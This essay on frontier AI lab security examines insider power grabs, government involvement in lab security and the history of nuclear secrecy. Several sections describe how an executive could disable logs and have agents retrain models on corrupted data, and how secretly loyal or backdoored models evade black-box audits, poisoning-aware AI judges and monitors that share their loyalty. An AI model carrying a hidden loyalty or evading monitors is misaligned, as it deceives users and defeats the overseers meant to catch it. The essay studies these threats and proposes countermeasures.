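Security can also concentrate knowledge within the lab. If staff work in strict compartments, a small team could use an unreleased model to plan a political campaign or break into a rival's systems, and most colleagues would not know the model existed.

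AI agents reduce the number of human witnesses further. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how labs are delegating research, then the review of that research, and eventually decisions to AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model. But an executive who once needed hundreds of engineers for a secret project may soon need only agents and a few allies. The paper's main concern is misaligned agents, but having fewer witnesses would also help a disloyal executive.

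### How a small group could use AI to take power

A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them.
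- The leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service and later carry out a coup.
- A few senior people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons development, and use them to gain power gradually until they could seize the rest.

The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires. If a model can write code but can't run a ministry or a battalion, its owner still needs people to cooperate. A company executive also has no army at the start, so he would have to persuade a government to adopt his models or find another way to overpower it.

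In a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a chief executive does this by having AI agents retrain the company's models on corrupted data while oversight is disabled. The next model appears to follow the company's published rules but really serves him, and government oversight arrives too late. The company is very secretive but has poor security. Fear of spies keeps its teams from talking to one another, yet managers never made security a priority because they thought it would slow research.

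The group's members gave estimates ranging from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI does not take over. These are guesses about an event with no precedent.

Secrecy would help with some steps of such a plan more than others.

| Step | How secrecy helps | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a large lead | Rivals can't learn the lab's methods | Several independent developers |
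| Hide what the model can do | Only one compartment knows | Test results that go to the board and outside evaluators |
| Use the model without safeguards | Few colleagues see the work | Logs that leaders can't switch off, and approval by a second person |
| Train in a secret loyalty | Auditors can't inspect the training | Signed records of training data and weights |
| Get an army or government to depend on the model | Buyers must trust the lab's claims | Inspection before purchase, and several suppliers |
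| Act openly against opponents | Little, apart from surprise | Opponents with comparable systems |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to frontier systems for several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Stronger protection of weights is compatible with all of this, since a court, a legislature or a rival company could use a model on the lab's servers without receiving the weights.

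### Why secret loyalties are hard to find

A secret loyalty could serve a state, a company or one of the lab's own executives, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models and get them past black-box audits, in which testers only query the model. It also describes a frontier model in public use that consistently consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can favour one person without telling its users, but not that anyone deliberately trained this model to do so, as a secret loyalty would require.

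Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, classifies secret loyalties partly by how many situations activate them. Like backdoors, they are easiest to hide when very few situations activate them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that such narrow loyalties can escape auditors who only query a model. Models without a trained loyalty also gave some loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts, so a suspicious answer does not prove that a model has a secret loyalty.

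Auditors could also check the training data, but they might miss poisoned data. IAPS cites a poisoning method that defeated an AI judge even though researchers had told the judge exactly how the method worked. An auditor who can inspect training records still has more evidence than one who can only ask questions, so secrecy about training data would help a disloyal executive.

Banerjee also sees an advantage for defenders, because secret loyalties at different companies would probably be unrelated, so one company's model could help check another's. This works only if at least two developers have models good enough to do the checking. A stolen copy of a model would be a poor substitute for an independently developed one, because it would contain any loyalty hidden in the original.

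### How security restrains a lab's own leaders

Many of the controls that stop a thief would also hinder an executive who wanted to misuse a model. If every approved version of the model has a digital signature, he can't secretly replace one with an altered version. If two people must approve any change to the training data, he needs an accomplice. If the lab keeps logs that nobody can edit, he risks leaving evidence of what he asked the model to do. The draft SL5 standard forbids even staff with the highest clearance from being alone in the protected rooms.

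Weak security would make a disloyal executive harder to catch. If hundreds of people at a lab could alter a model without leaving a record, an executive who had planted a secret loyalty in it could blame a hacker or a junior engineer, and investigators might be unable to prove otherwise.

A lab's leader might not be the person most likely to tamper with its models. IAPS considers foreign states the most likely to do so and insiders moderately likely. It counts junior researchers among the insiders because they work directly on training and attract less attention than executives. Leaving a lab insecure to weaken its leaders would also help foreign states and other insiders tamper with its models.

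Theft can also give power to someone worse. A dictator who already controls the army, police and courts has fewer steps left than a company executive. He could use a stolen model to watch the population and replace officials who might disobey him, the first route that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. The lab would still have its model, so the theft would create a second powerful group without reducing the lab's power over its own country.

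A second holder might restrain the first if the two are rivals. For example, two hostile governments with equally capable models could deter each other from attacking. But that deterrence does little to protect people from their own government.

### Do the controls bind executives?

Security restrains leaders only if they can't exempt themselves from it. IAPS warns that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. It cites Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what unaccountable, concentrated power can lead to. None of these cases involved AI, but in each one, people at the company kept a serious deception going for years despite audits or regulation.

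Existing promises do not fill this gap. The insiders whom Anthropic excluded from its 2025 security standard presumably include its chief executive, who can request a good deal of access. The law may not fill it either. Where no foreign government is involved, IAPS expects American prosecutors to rely on the main computer-crime statute, but thinks no court has decided whether that statute covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

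Somebody must also read the logs. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people review about 50. Suppose an executive's secret project produced 200 flagged records in a week. If reviewers chose records at random, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the 200 (1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰). In practice, automated filters first pick out cases for reviewers, so the real chance could be much higher. It could also be close to zero if the executive can adjust the filters, or if the monitoring model shares the loyalty it is supposed to detect.

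Security controls can therefore bind an executive only if they are partly independent of him. He should not be able to dismiss the second person in a two-person rule. The logs should go automatically to a board committee or an outside evaluator with the time and tools to search them. Any emergency override should alert that committee or evaluator immediately, and several keyholders should have to sign a new model before anyone can use it.

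These arrangements have their own problems. Copies of the logs give thieves another target, and an approval rule could delay the response to a real attack. The keyholders could also conspire with the executive. Controls on individuals do not restrain a lab whose whole leadership agrees on a plan, so rivals, courts and governments still need to be able to resist such a lab.

### The case for some concentration

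Some people accept more concentrated power if it limits how many people have dangerous capabilities. They argue that advanced AI might make some weapons much cheaper to build than to defend against. Nobody can recall a model once it has spread, so one mistake could be permanent.

They doubt that the alternatives would be enough. Better defences would have to work against every such weapon, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Deterrence becomes less reliable as the number of armed groups grows, and may never work on a terrorist who doesn't mind dying. Controls on materials are harder to enforce if the materials are common and the weapon is cheap. They conclude that a few organisations, or perhaps a single national project, must hold the most capable models, and that somebody needs enough power to stop others from building them. As training gets cheaper, that enforcement would have to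 reach more people.

One reply is that a society can limit the number of models without limiting the number of people who control them. A legislature could set the rules for a few closely guarded models, and courts and outside evaluators could check that the operators followed those rules. This is appealing but hard to arrange, because the operators could ignore the legislature unless the technical controls were strong.

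Others would rather spread similar capabilities among many groups and invest heavily in defence. This approach is more plausible if no group is far ahead and defences improve as quickly as weapons, but it fails if even one cheap weapon has no defence.

A more optimistic defence of concentration is that even a single ruler would probably treat people well, because advanced AI would make it extremely cheap to give everyone a good life. But the ruler would have to want to, and the people most willing to seize power may well be less kind than most. Nobody could remove a cruel ruler, so letting one person take power could be as permanent a mistake as releasing a dangerous model.

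A simple formula shows how the two dangers pull in opposite directions. Let n be the number of groups with the most capable models. Suppose a single holder would have a probability c of seizing power, and that n holders restrain one another enough to reduce this to c/n. Suppose each holder also has a probability m of causing a catastrophe through misuse or carelessness. The total risk is roughly

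R = c/n + mn

Total risk is lowest when n is near √(c/m). If c is 20% and m is 2%, total risk is 22% with one holder, about 13% with three, and 22% again with ten. If controls on leaders reduced c to 2%, total risk would be lowest with one holder, at 4%. If the holders were more careful and m fell to 0.2% while c stayed at 20%, it would be lowest with ten.

Real holders differ, and nobody knows c or m. The formula still shows that the danger of misuse is a reason to limit the number of holders, but not by itself a reason to have only one. Keeping out terrorists and gangs removes the holders with the highest m, who are unlikely to restrain an ambitious executive anyway. Excluding every competent rival is harder to justify unless strong controls bind the remaining holders.

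### One lab under two sets of rules

Suppose a lab has an unreleased model that would give whoever controls it a large advantage over any government. The lab has recently adopted security that stops most states from stealing its models. Its chief executive decides to train the next model to secretly serve him.

Under the first set of rules, he may override any control. He announces a confidential security project, puts two allies in charge, and turns off its logs, saying they might leak. Agents prepare the training data, and he signs the finished model himself. Other employees know only that there is a new model. Outside evaluators query it and find nothing unusual, and government departments begin to use it.

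The second set of rules gives the same protection against thieves but makes no exceptions for leaders. A board committee and an embedded evaluator receive a list of all projects and a live copy of the logs. Each batch of training data has a record of who approved it. Three of five keyholders must sign any new model, and the executive can't dismiss them on his own. To go ahead, he would have to win over several people, and any of them could report him.

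Invented numbers show how much the difference matters. Suppose a takeover by the executive would cause 100 units of harm, a theft by a foreign state would cause 20, and there is a 10% chance that the executive attempts a takeover.

| | Weak security | Strong security, leaders exempt | Strong security that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that an attempted takeover succeeds | 30% | 80% | 10% |
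| Expected harm from theft | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm from takeover | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Total expected harm | 7 | 9 | 2 |

Compared with weak security, strong security that exempts leaders adds 2 units of expected harm, while strong security that also applies to them prevents 5. Both versions stop thieves equally well.

On these numbers, only the version of strong security that binds the executive is robust to disagreement about him. If a is the probability that he attempts a takeover, strong security that exempts him is worth 3 − 50a, so it is beneficial only if a is below 6%. Strong security that binds him is worth 3 + 20a, which is positive for every value of a, so people who trust him and people who don't could both support it. The AI Futures Project team's guesses of 2% to 20% are for a successful takeover rather than an attempt, but they suggest that even close colleagues might disagree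 about whether the version that exempts him is beneficial.

The binding version passes only if its controls work. If half of all attempts succeeded despite the controls, this version would be worth 3 − 20a and would do more harm than good when a was above 15%.

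## What does government involvement in lab security bring with it?

A government can give a lab protection that no company can buy, and a lab probably needs that protection to reach SL5. But officials who help guard a model may also want to use it first, influence its release, decide who works on it and restrict what the lab says about it.

### Why a company is unlikely to reach SL5 alone

Labs can hire people who know how spies work. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, most such jobs at AI firms pay between $200,000 and $500,000, and there are too few experienced candidates to fill them.

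However, a former intelligence officer no longer sees what her old agency collects, and a company has no power to search a suspect's home. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that searches of his home and devices found similar components, along with photographs of another meeting room. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's AI task force, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go but did not say a state was behind it.

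People who worked on RAND's original security levels have proposed a two-to-three-year "national AI security sprint", in a paper published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They want the White House to coordinate the defence, intelligence, energy and commerce agencies.

| What SL5 needs | Why a company struggles to provide it | What the proposal asks of the government |
|---|---|---|
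| Intelligence about attackers | Much of it is classified | Regular threat reports, and faster clearances for key staff |
| Realistic tests | Commercial testers can't reproduce a leading state's methods | Quarterly attacks led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' logins |
| Trustworthy staff | Employment law limits background checks | Screening methods for sensitive jobs, and legal exemptions where necessary |
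| Trustworthy equipment | Parts pass through many suppliers, and the government has kept some anti-tampering technology to itself | A map of the supply chain, lists of approved suppliers, and help putting protective technology into ordinary chips |
| A secure site | No existing site can defend a frontier model against a leading state and still make full use of it | A feasibility study, small pilot sites, then large government-owned data centres |

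The large sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. A leading lab might be able to raise that much, but IFP gives two reasons why it probably wouldn't spend it on security. First, much of the harm from weak security would fall on other people. If a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Second, a lab that paid for SL5 alone would fall behind competitors that did not.

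Under the proposal, the tools for SL5 would be ready without labs having to adopt it immediately, so that the country could switch quickly if a model became important enough. The pilot sites would only run finished models, and could take in a model found after training to need much better protection. RAND more recently found that proven technology could already support such a site, which suggests that labs need the government less for running models at SL5 than for doing research at that level.

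### What the state may want in return

The US government has already asked for early access to models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and would choose those partners together with the government. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities.

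Officials would therefore get early use of a model and some influence over its release, although the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Companies also have some leverage. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Trump abruptly cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft in May after overnight pressure from technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

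A lab would have less leverage if the government owned its secure data centre. Under IFP's proposal, the pilot sites would also run sensitive work for government clients. In a crisis, officials could insist that their own work came first, and the lab might have nowhere else safe to run its model.

The government can also act without offering any help. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order covered its own foreign employees. The company couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends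 Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, which better protection of the weights would not have fixed.

Classification could do more lasting harm to oversight. If intelligence agencies supply information about attackers or help design a lab's defences, they will want to keep some of what they contribute secret. An outside evaluator without a clearance might then be unable to check whether the defences work. A lab might also learn from an NSA assessment that its model is unusually dangerous and be unable to explain why to the public.

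Foreign regulators could also get less information. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that a model's answers can sometimes count as controlled technology. A lab might therefore need a licence to send some dangerous test results to the EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute. American investigators tracking a spy might also want a lab to stay quiet about a theft that the European Code requires it to report. An agreement on government help could settle in advance which safety information the lab may always share.

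Government involvement also benefits people who distrust the lab, because a company's chief executive can't dismiss an NSA inspector or overrule a government test. Whether this makes the public safer depends on what restrains the officials, especially if they themselves want to misuse the model.

### Vetting and foreign-born researchers

Frontier labs rely heavily on foreign researchers, so a security rule that drove them away could slow American labs. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. By another count, 38% of those who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Almost three-quarters of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions.

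The article recommends scaling background checks to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run tests for weapons-related abilities would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest checks, repeated throughout their employment.

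California law makes vetting job candidates harder. An employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the scope of the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy, which could reveal what the investigators know about a foreign intelligence service. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in early June 2026, offers willing labs help with vetting. The government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the lab only a recommendation. This would solve the disclosure problem, but a researcher could lose her job over an accusation that neither she nor the lab could examine.

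Chinese citizens would face extra restrictions even under graduated vetting. Some export licence exemptions cover citizens of partner countries, but China has no comparable exemption. Under the rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens, so a lab might have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests.

Government security measures have gone wrong in the United States before. In 1950, the government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, because it suspected him of communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

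The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese ties or funding rather than theft, and several collapsed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 Chinese American academics near the end of the programme and published the results in 2023. Some 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. This suggests that a badly targeted campaign can frighten far more people than it prosecutes, although the pandemic and wider hostility towards Asian Americans may have contributed to the fear. The survey didn't measure how many academics left, and it couldn't show how much espionage the programme had deterred.

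Since 2018, American research security has also included milder measures. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) lists standard disclosure forms, a requirement to declare all research funding, and a ban on joining certain foreign recruitment programmes. These measures are closer to what graduated vetting would involve, because they deal with a person's commitments rather than their origins.

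Lawmakers may still prefer broad restrictions. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two Republican senators urged the administration to curb Chinese citizens' access to the government's national laboratories, which Chinese citizens had visited more than 5,000 times in a year. Those laboratories do government-funded science and are not AI companies. But IFP wants its proposed large secure data centres to operate in a similar way, so AI researchers who worked there could face the same restrictions.

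### Would one Western project be safer than several?

The deepest form of government involvement would be a single Western AGI project, formed by merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one. In a late-2024 essay, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar concluded that this would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stressed that they were very uncertain.

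Merging the labs into one project would leave fewer security systems to defend and let that project use all the available money and government expertise. But the merged project would also be a more tempting target, and foreign states might attack it earlier and harder. It could have more weak points than the separate labs if it employed more people in more buildings than they did combined.

Suppose three equally capable labs each have a 20% chance of losing their weights to a rival state. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the state robs at least one lab is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Merging the labs into one project then reduces the risk if that project's chance of being robbed is below 49%. If the thefts instead depend on the same flaw in shared equipment, so that the state robs all three labs or none, the overall chance is 20%. To reduce the risk, the merged project would then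 have to be better protected than each lab is now, and it would also be a more attractive target.

One commenter argued that several projects would never be as secure as a single project, because a thief only needs to find the weakest. Davidson and Hadshar think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies, though they admit that auditing compliance might be difficult.

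Another commenter objected to comparing projects at the same date instead of at the same level of capability. A merged project might attract more attacks in 2028 because it had a better model by then. The commenter argued that for an equally good model, the incentive to steal would be the same and the merged project's security would be better. Hadshar replied that China would see the merger itself as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate, and would try harder even if the models were equally good. This effect might be weaker if the government merged the labs for safety rather than to beat China. It also applies mainly to rival states, so a merger is more likely to keep out criminals and weaker states than China.

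The effect on racing is similarly uncertain. Merging the American companies would stop them from racing one another, but regulation might also slow them down, and a merger would remove competitors who sometimes expose one another's mistakes. Combining the companies' chips could extend the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

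John Wentworth, another commenter, thought the essay had missed the most important effect of centralisation, that it would greatly slow AI progress. He cited fusion energy research, which he said slowed drastically after funding was concentrated on one design. Another reader replied that fusion had probably stalled because the necessary materials and electronics did not yet exist. People who think alignment is hard might welcome such a slowdown, but those mainly worried about China would not.

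A merger would most clearly concentrate power. The remaining project would be much closer to the government, have no domestic competitor able to expose its misconduct, and have less reason to sell its best models to the public. Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting the project to training and testing models and requiring it to share access with companies that could adapt and sell them. They point out that leaders could abandon such rules more easily than they could escape competition.

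Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. A commenter noted that if the risk is much higher, the number of projects matters less than how careful the first successful one is. Davidson and Hadshar think that how well the projects are run matters more than whether they are merged. They therefore favour work that would help in both cases, including research on better information security, which can be robustly beneficial even if a merger is not.

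### Where the main governments stand in late 2026

The US government has created several bodies to deal with advanced AI but has not set a minimum security standard for labs. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton is also the second person to hold the informal title of AI czar, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The task force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

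The task force is also reviewing how companies report breaches and hacks to the government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. If such a rule covered thefts as well as harm caused by AI agents, the government would get much better evidence about the threat. The public would benefit only if officials published some of that evidence.

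On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose work includes coordinating cases against foreign states that misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. But the administration has disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce strike force against technology theft, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The Times found that spies from China, Russia and Gulf states were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively. Former officials had told Congress in July that American agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

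Some members of Congress want the government to have more power over AI models. A July bill would let it shut down or restrict risky ones (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A November bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30. Companies would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Both bills mainly concern what models can do, and neither would necessarily make them harder to steal.

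According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

Britain has less to guard because most of Google DeepMind's data centres are in the United States, though its headquarters are in London. The British government mainly gives security advice and tests models through its AI Security Institute, with the labs' voluntary cooperation. Its 2025 code of practice for AI cybersecurity is also voluntary.

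China's government has more direct power over its companies. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so the state has not imposed general secrecy on their work.

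### Would the government step in anyway?

Davidson and Hadshar expect the US government to be heavily involved in AGI no matter how many projects there are, though it could work through contracts and partnerships. A commenter on their essay thought the government might not need new laws, because officials could ask a lab to keep them informed about important decisions, and the lab would understand that refusing might lead to something worse.

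If government involvement is likely anyway, a lab that secures itself early might still delay it by preventing the theft that would provoke a takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that the government would take control with a probability of 50% after a major theft and 10% otherwise. If better security cuts the chance of such a theft from 40% to 10%, the chance of a takeover falls from 26% to 14%. But if the lab relies on government sites and staff for this security, officials may find a takeover easier even without a theft. If that raised the 10% to 20%, the overall chance of a takeover would be 23%, only slightly below the original 26%. Under these assumptions, a lab lowers the chance of a takeover more by using measures it can complete by itself, such as those for SL3.

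Early preparation could also make government intervention less crude. Anthropic shut off two models worldwide in June partly because it could not tell which users were foreign. A lab with graduated access and good records could obey a narrower order without locking out its customers. It could also show officials which employees can reach the weights, which would weaken the case for banning foreign staff altogether. These measures would not have let Anthropic keep its foreign employees working on those models in June, because the order covered every foreign national.

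## What did nuclear secrecy gain and cost?

The United States built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War and made nuclear knowledge secret by law after the war. Soviet spies stole much of the design anyway, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Supporters of stricter security at AI labs can point to that theft, and opponents can point to what American officials later used secrecy to hide.

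### From voluntary silence to "born secret"

Scientists began nuclear secrecy themselves. In early 1939, weeks after the discovery of nuclear fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, published anyway. Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had more success in the United States, where journals were voluntarily delaying sensitive papers by 1940. According to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), which discusses Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the scientists soon lost control of the practice to the government.

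Secrecy itself revealed information. The review *Stalin and the Bomb* recounts that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had suddenly vanished from American publications. He concluded that the Americans were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He divided the work into compartments and added secrecy oaths, codenames, background checks and deliberate misinformation.

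On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published the physicist Henry Smyth's surprisingly full account of the project. The Smyth Report explained the basic physics and the main administrative decisions. It said much less about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which were harder to reproduce. It also gave scientists a clear limit on what they could say, since they could safely discuss whatever it contained. Soviet bomb designers read it too, and a Russian edition appeared in 1946.

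Scientists, officials and the public then argued about whether secrecy worked and whether it suited a democracy, a dispute that Wellerstein's *Restricted data* calls the "problem of secrecy". Congress largely settled the legal question with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), and using that material for power, unless the AEC decided the data was safe to publish.

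Normally a document is public until an official classifies it. Under the Act, nuclear information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person had no connection to the government. Lawyers later called this rule "born secret". Its supporters thought the bomb was so uniquely dangerous that ordinary secrecy law was not enough (D'Agostino, 2021).

### What the spies took and how much time it saved

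*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Groves's security staff read mail and listened to telephone calls but didn't catch a single spy at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British delegation in 1944. He later admitted that he had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1942 (MI5, *Klaus Fuchs*). Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets.

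Fuchs explained implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. He also supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions, and later described early work on the hydrogen bomb. He had legitimate access to nearly all of this, so locks and fences did not stop him.

Detecting the spies took years. Investigators in Canada found Fuchs's name in a notebook during an earlier spy case, according to Time's *SPIES*, but nobody connected it with him until much later. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by decrypting Soviet cables. Historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. An official who reviewed the laboratory's record in 1948 would have found no confirmed theft of bomb designs, although the Soviet Union had received them three years earlier.

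Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union vary. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, and the Nuclear Museum gives one to two years. The historian David Holloway puts the saving somewhat higher for all the intelligence together. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises his book, reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, which is 16 to 40 months after its actual test in August 1949.

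The American monopoly lasted about 49 months. If Fuchs saved the Soviet Union six months to two years, he shortened the monopoly by a tenth to a third.

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time the stolen information saved, because Soviet scientists didn't entirely trust it and repeated the work themselves. When former intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s, the scientists published records to defend their own achievements. They accepted that intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches but pointed out that it had left many questions unanswered.

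The time the Soviet Union saved through espionage also depended on which part of the work was slowest. Suppose it needed three years to design a bomb with stolen information and five without it, but four years to produce enough plutonium. The theft would then have brought the bomb forward by only one year, because the Soviets would still have had to wait for the plutonium. Wellerstein notes that producing fissile material is most of the work of making a bomb, and that the Soviets had to solve most of the production problems themselves.

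It is also unclear what the United States would have done with a longer monopoly. Holloway found that it never devised a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions from Stalin. Stalin expected threats and took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that he wouldn't give in to them. He also knew from Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had, only nine in 1946. A few more years of monopoly might still have mattered, for example by making Stalin more reluctant to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

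### Did secrecy stop anyone who had no spies?

Manhattan Project secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) found almost nothing published on whether the secrecy had worked. Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it did, because German intelligence might have learned something about the project and not believed it, or not told the right people.

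In 1940 Fermi found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and he agreed not to publish the measurement. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce and which Allied saboteurs later attacked. Publishing Fermi's measurement might have corrected their mistake. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since some German scientists suspected that impurities had affected the result, and the army may have rejected pure graphite because of its cost.

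The Soviets didn't always trust the information they stole. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected that his spies' reports were disinformation meant to trick the country into wasting money. The Soviet Union began its full-scale programme only after the bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked.

In the late 1940s many scientists argued that this had been the only real secret, and that anyone could discover the rest from nature. Groves and other well-informed generals replied that a new country would still have to reinvent many industrial techniques. They wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build, which could be worthwhile even if it couldn't stop them. Wellerstein finds some merit in both positions.

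Control of materials caused part of the delay. Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes a trust through which Groves controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. The resulting shortage significantly held back the Soviet project, even though its physicists understood the weapon quite well. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and no country has built its first bomb faster since, but that reflects the difficulty of the industrial work as much as the quality of American secrecy.

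### Decisions that too few people could check

After the Soviet test, American officials had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. They objected to the weapon on moral grounds and doubted that the existing design would work. Very few people outside government could examine either argument.

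President Truman ordered the work to continue on 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). According to the Bulletin, the case definitely influenced a second directive by Truman. The theft may therefore have made the United States more determined to race.

The government kept restricting the debate after the announcement. That spring, the AEC had *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue containing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Bethe maintained that the technical facts in the article were already public.

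A wider debate might have exposed the technical problems with the favoured design sooner. Calculations in 1950 showed that it would not work, and a workable design followed in 1951. But a wider debate might not have changed Truman's decision. A senator revealed the project on television in November 1949, and Wellerstein thinks that once the public knew of it, Truman had little choice but to approve it, because voters wanted to stay ahead. Openness does not guarantee restraint, so a better-informed public might not slow AI development.

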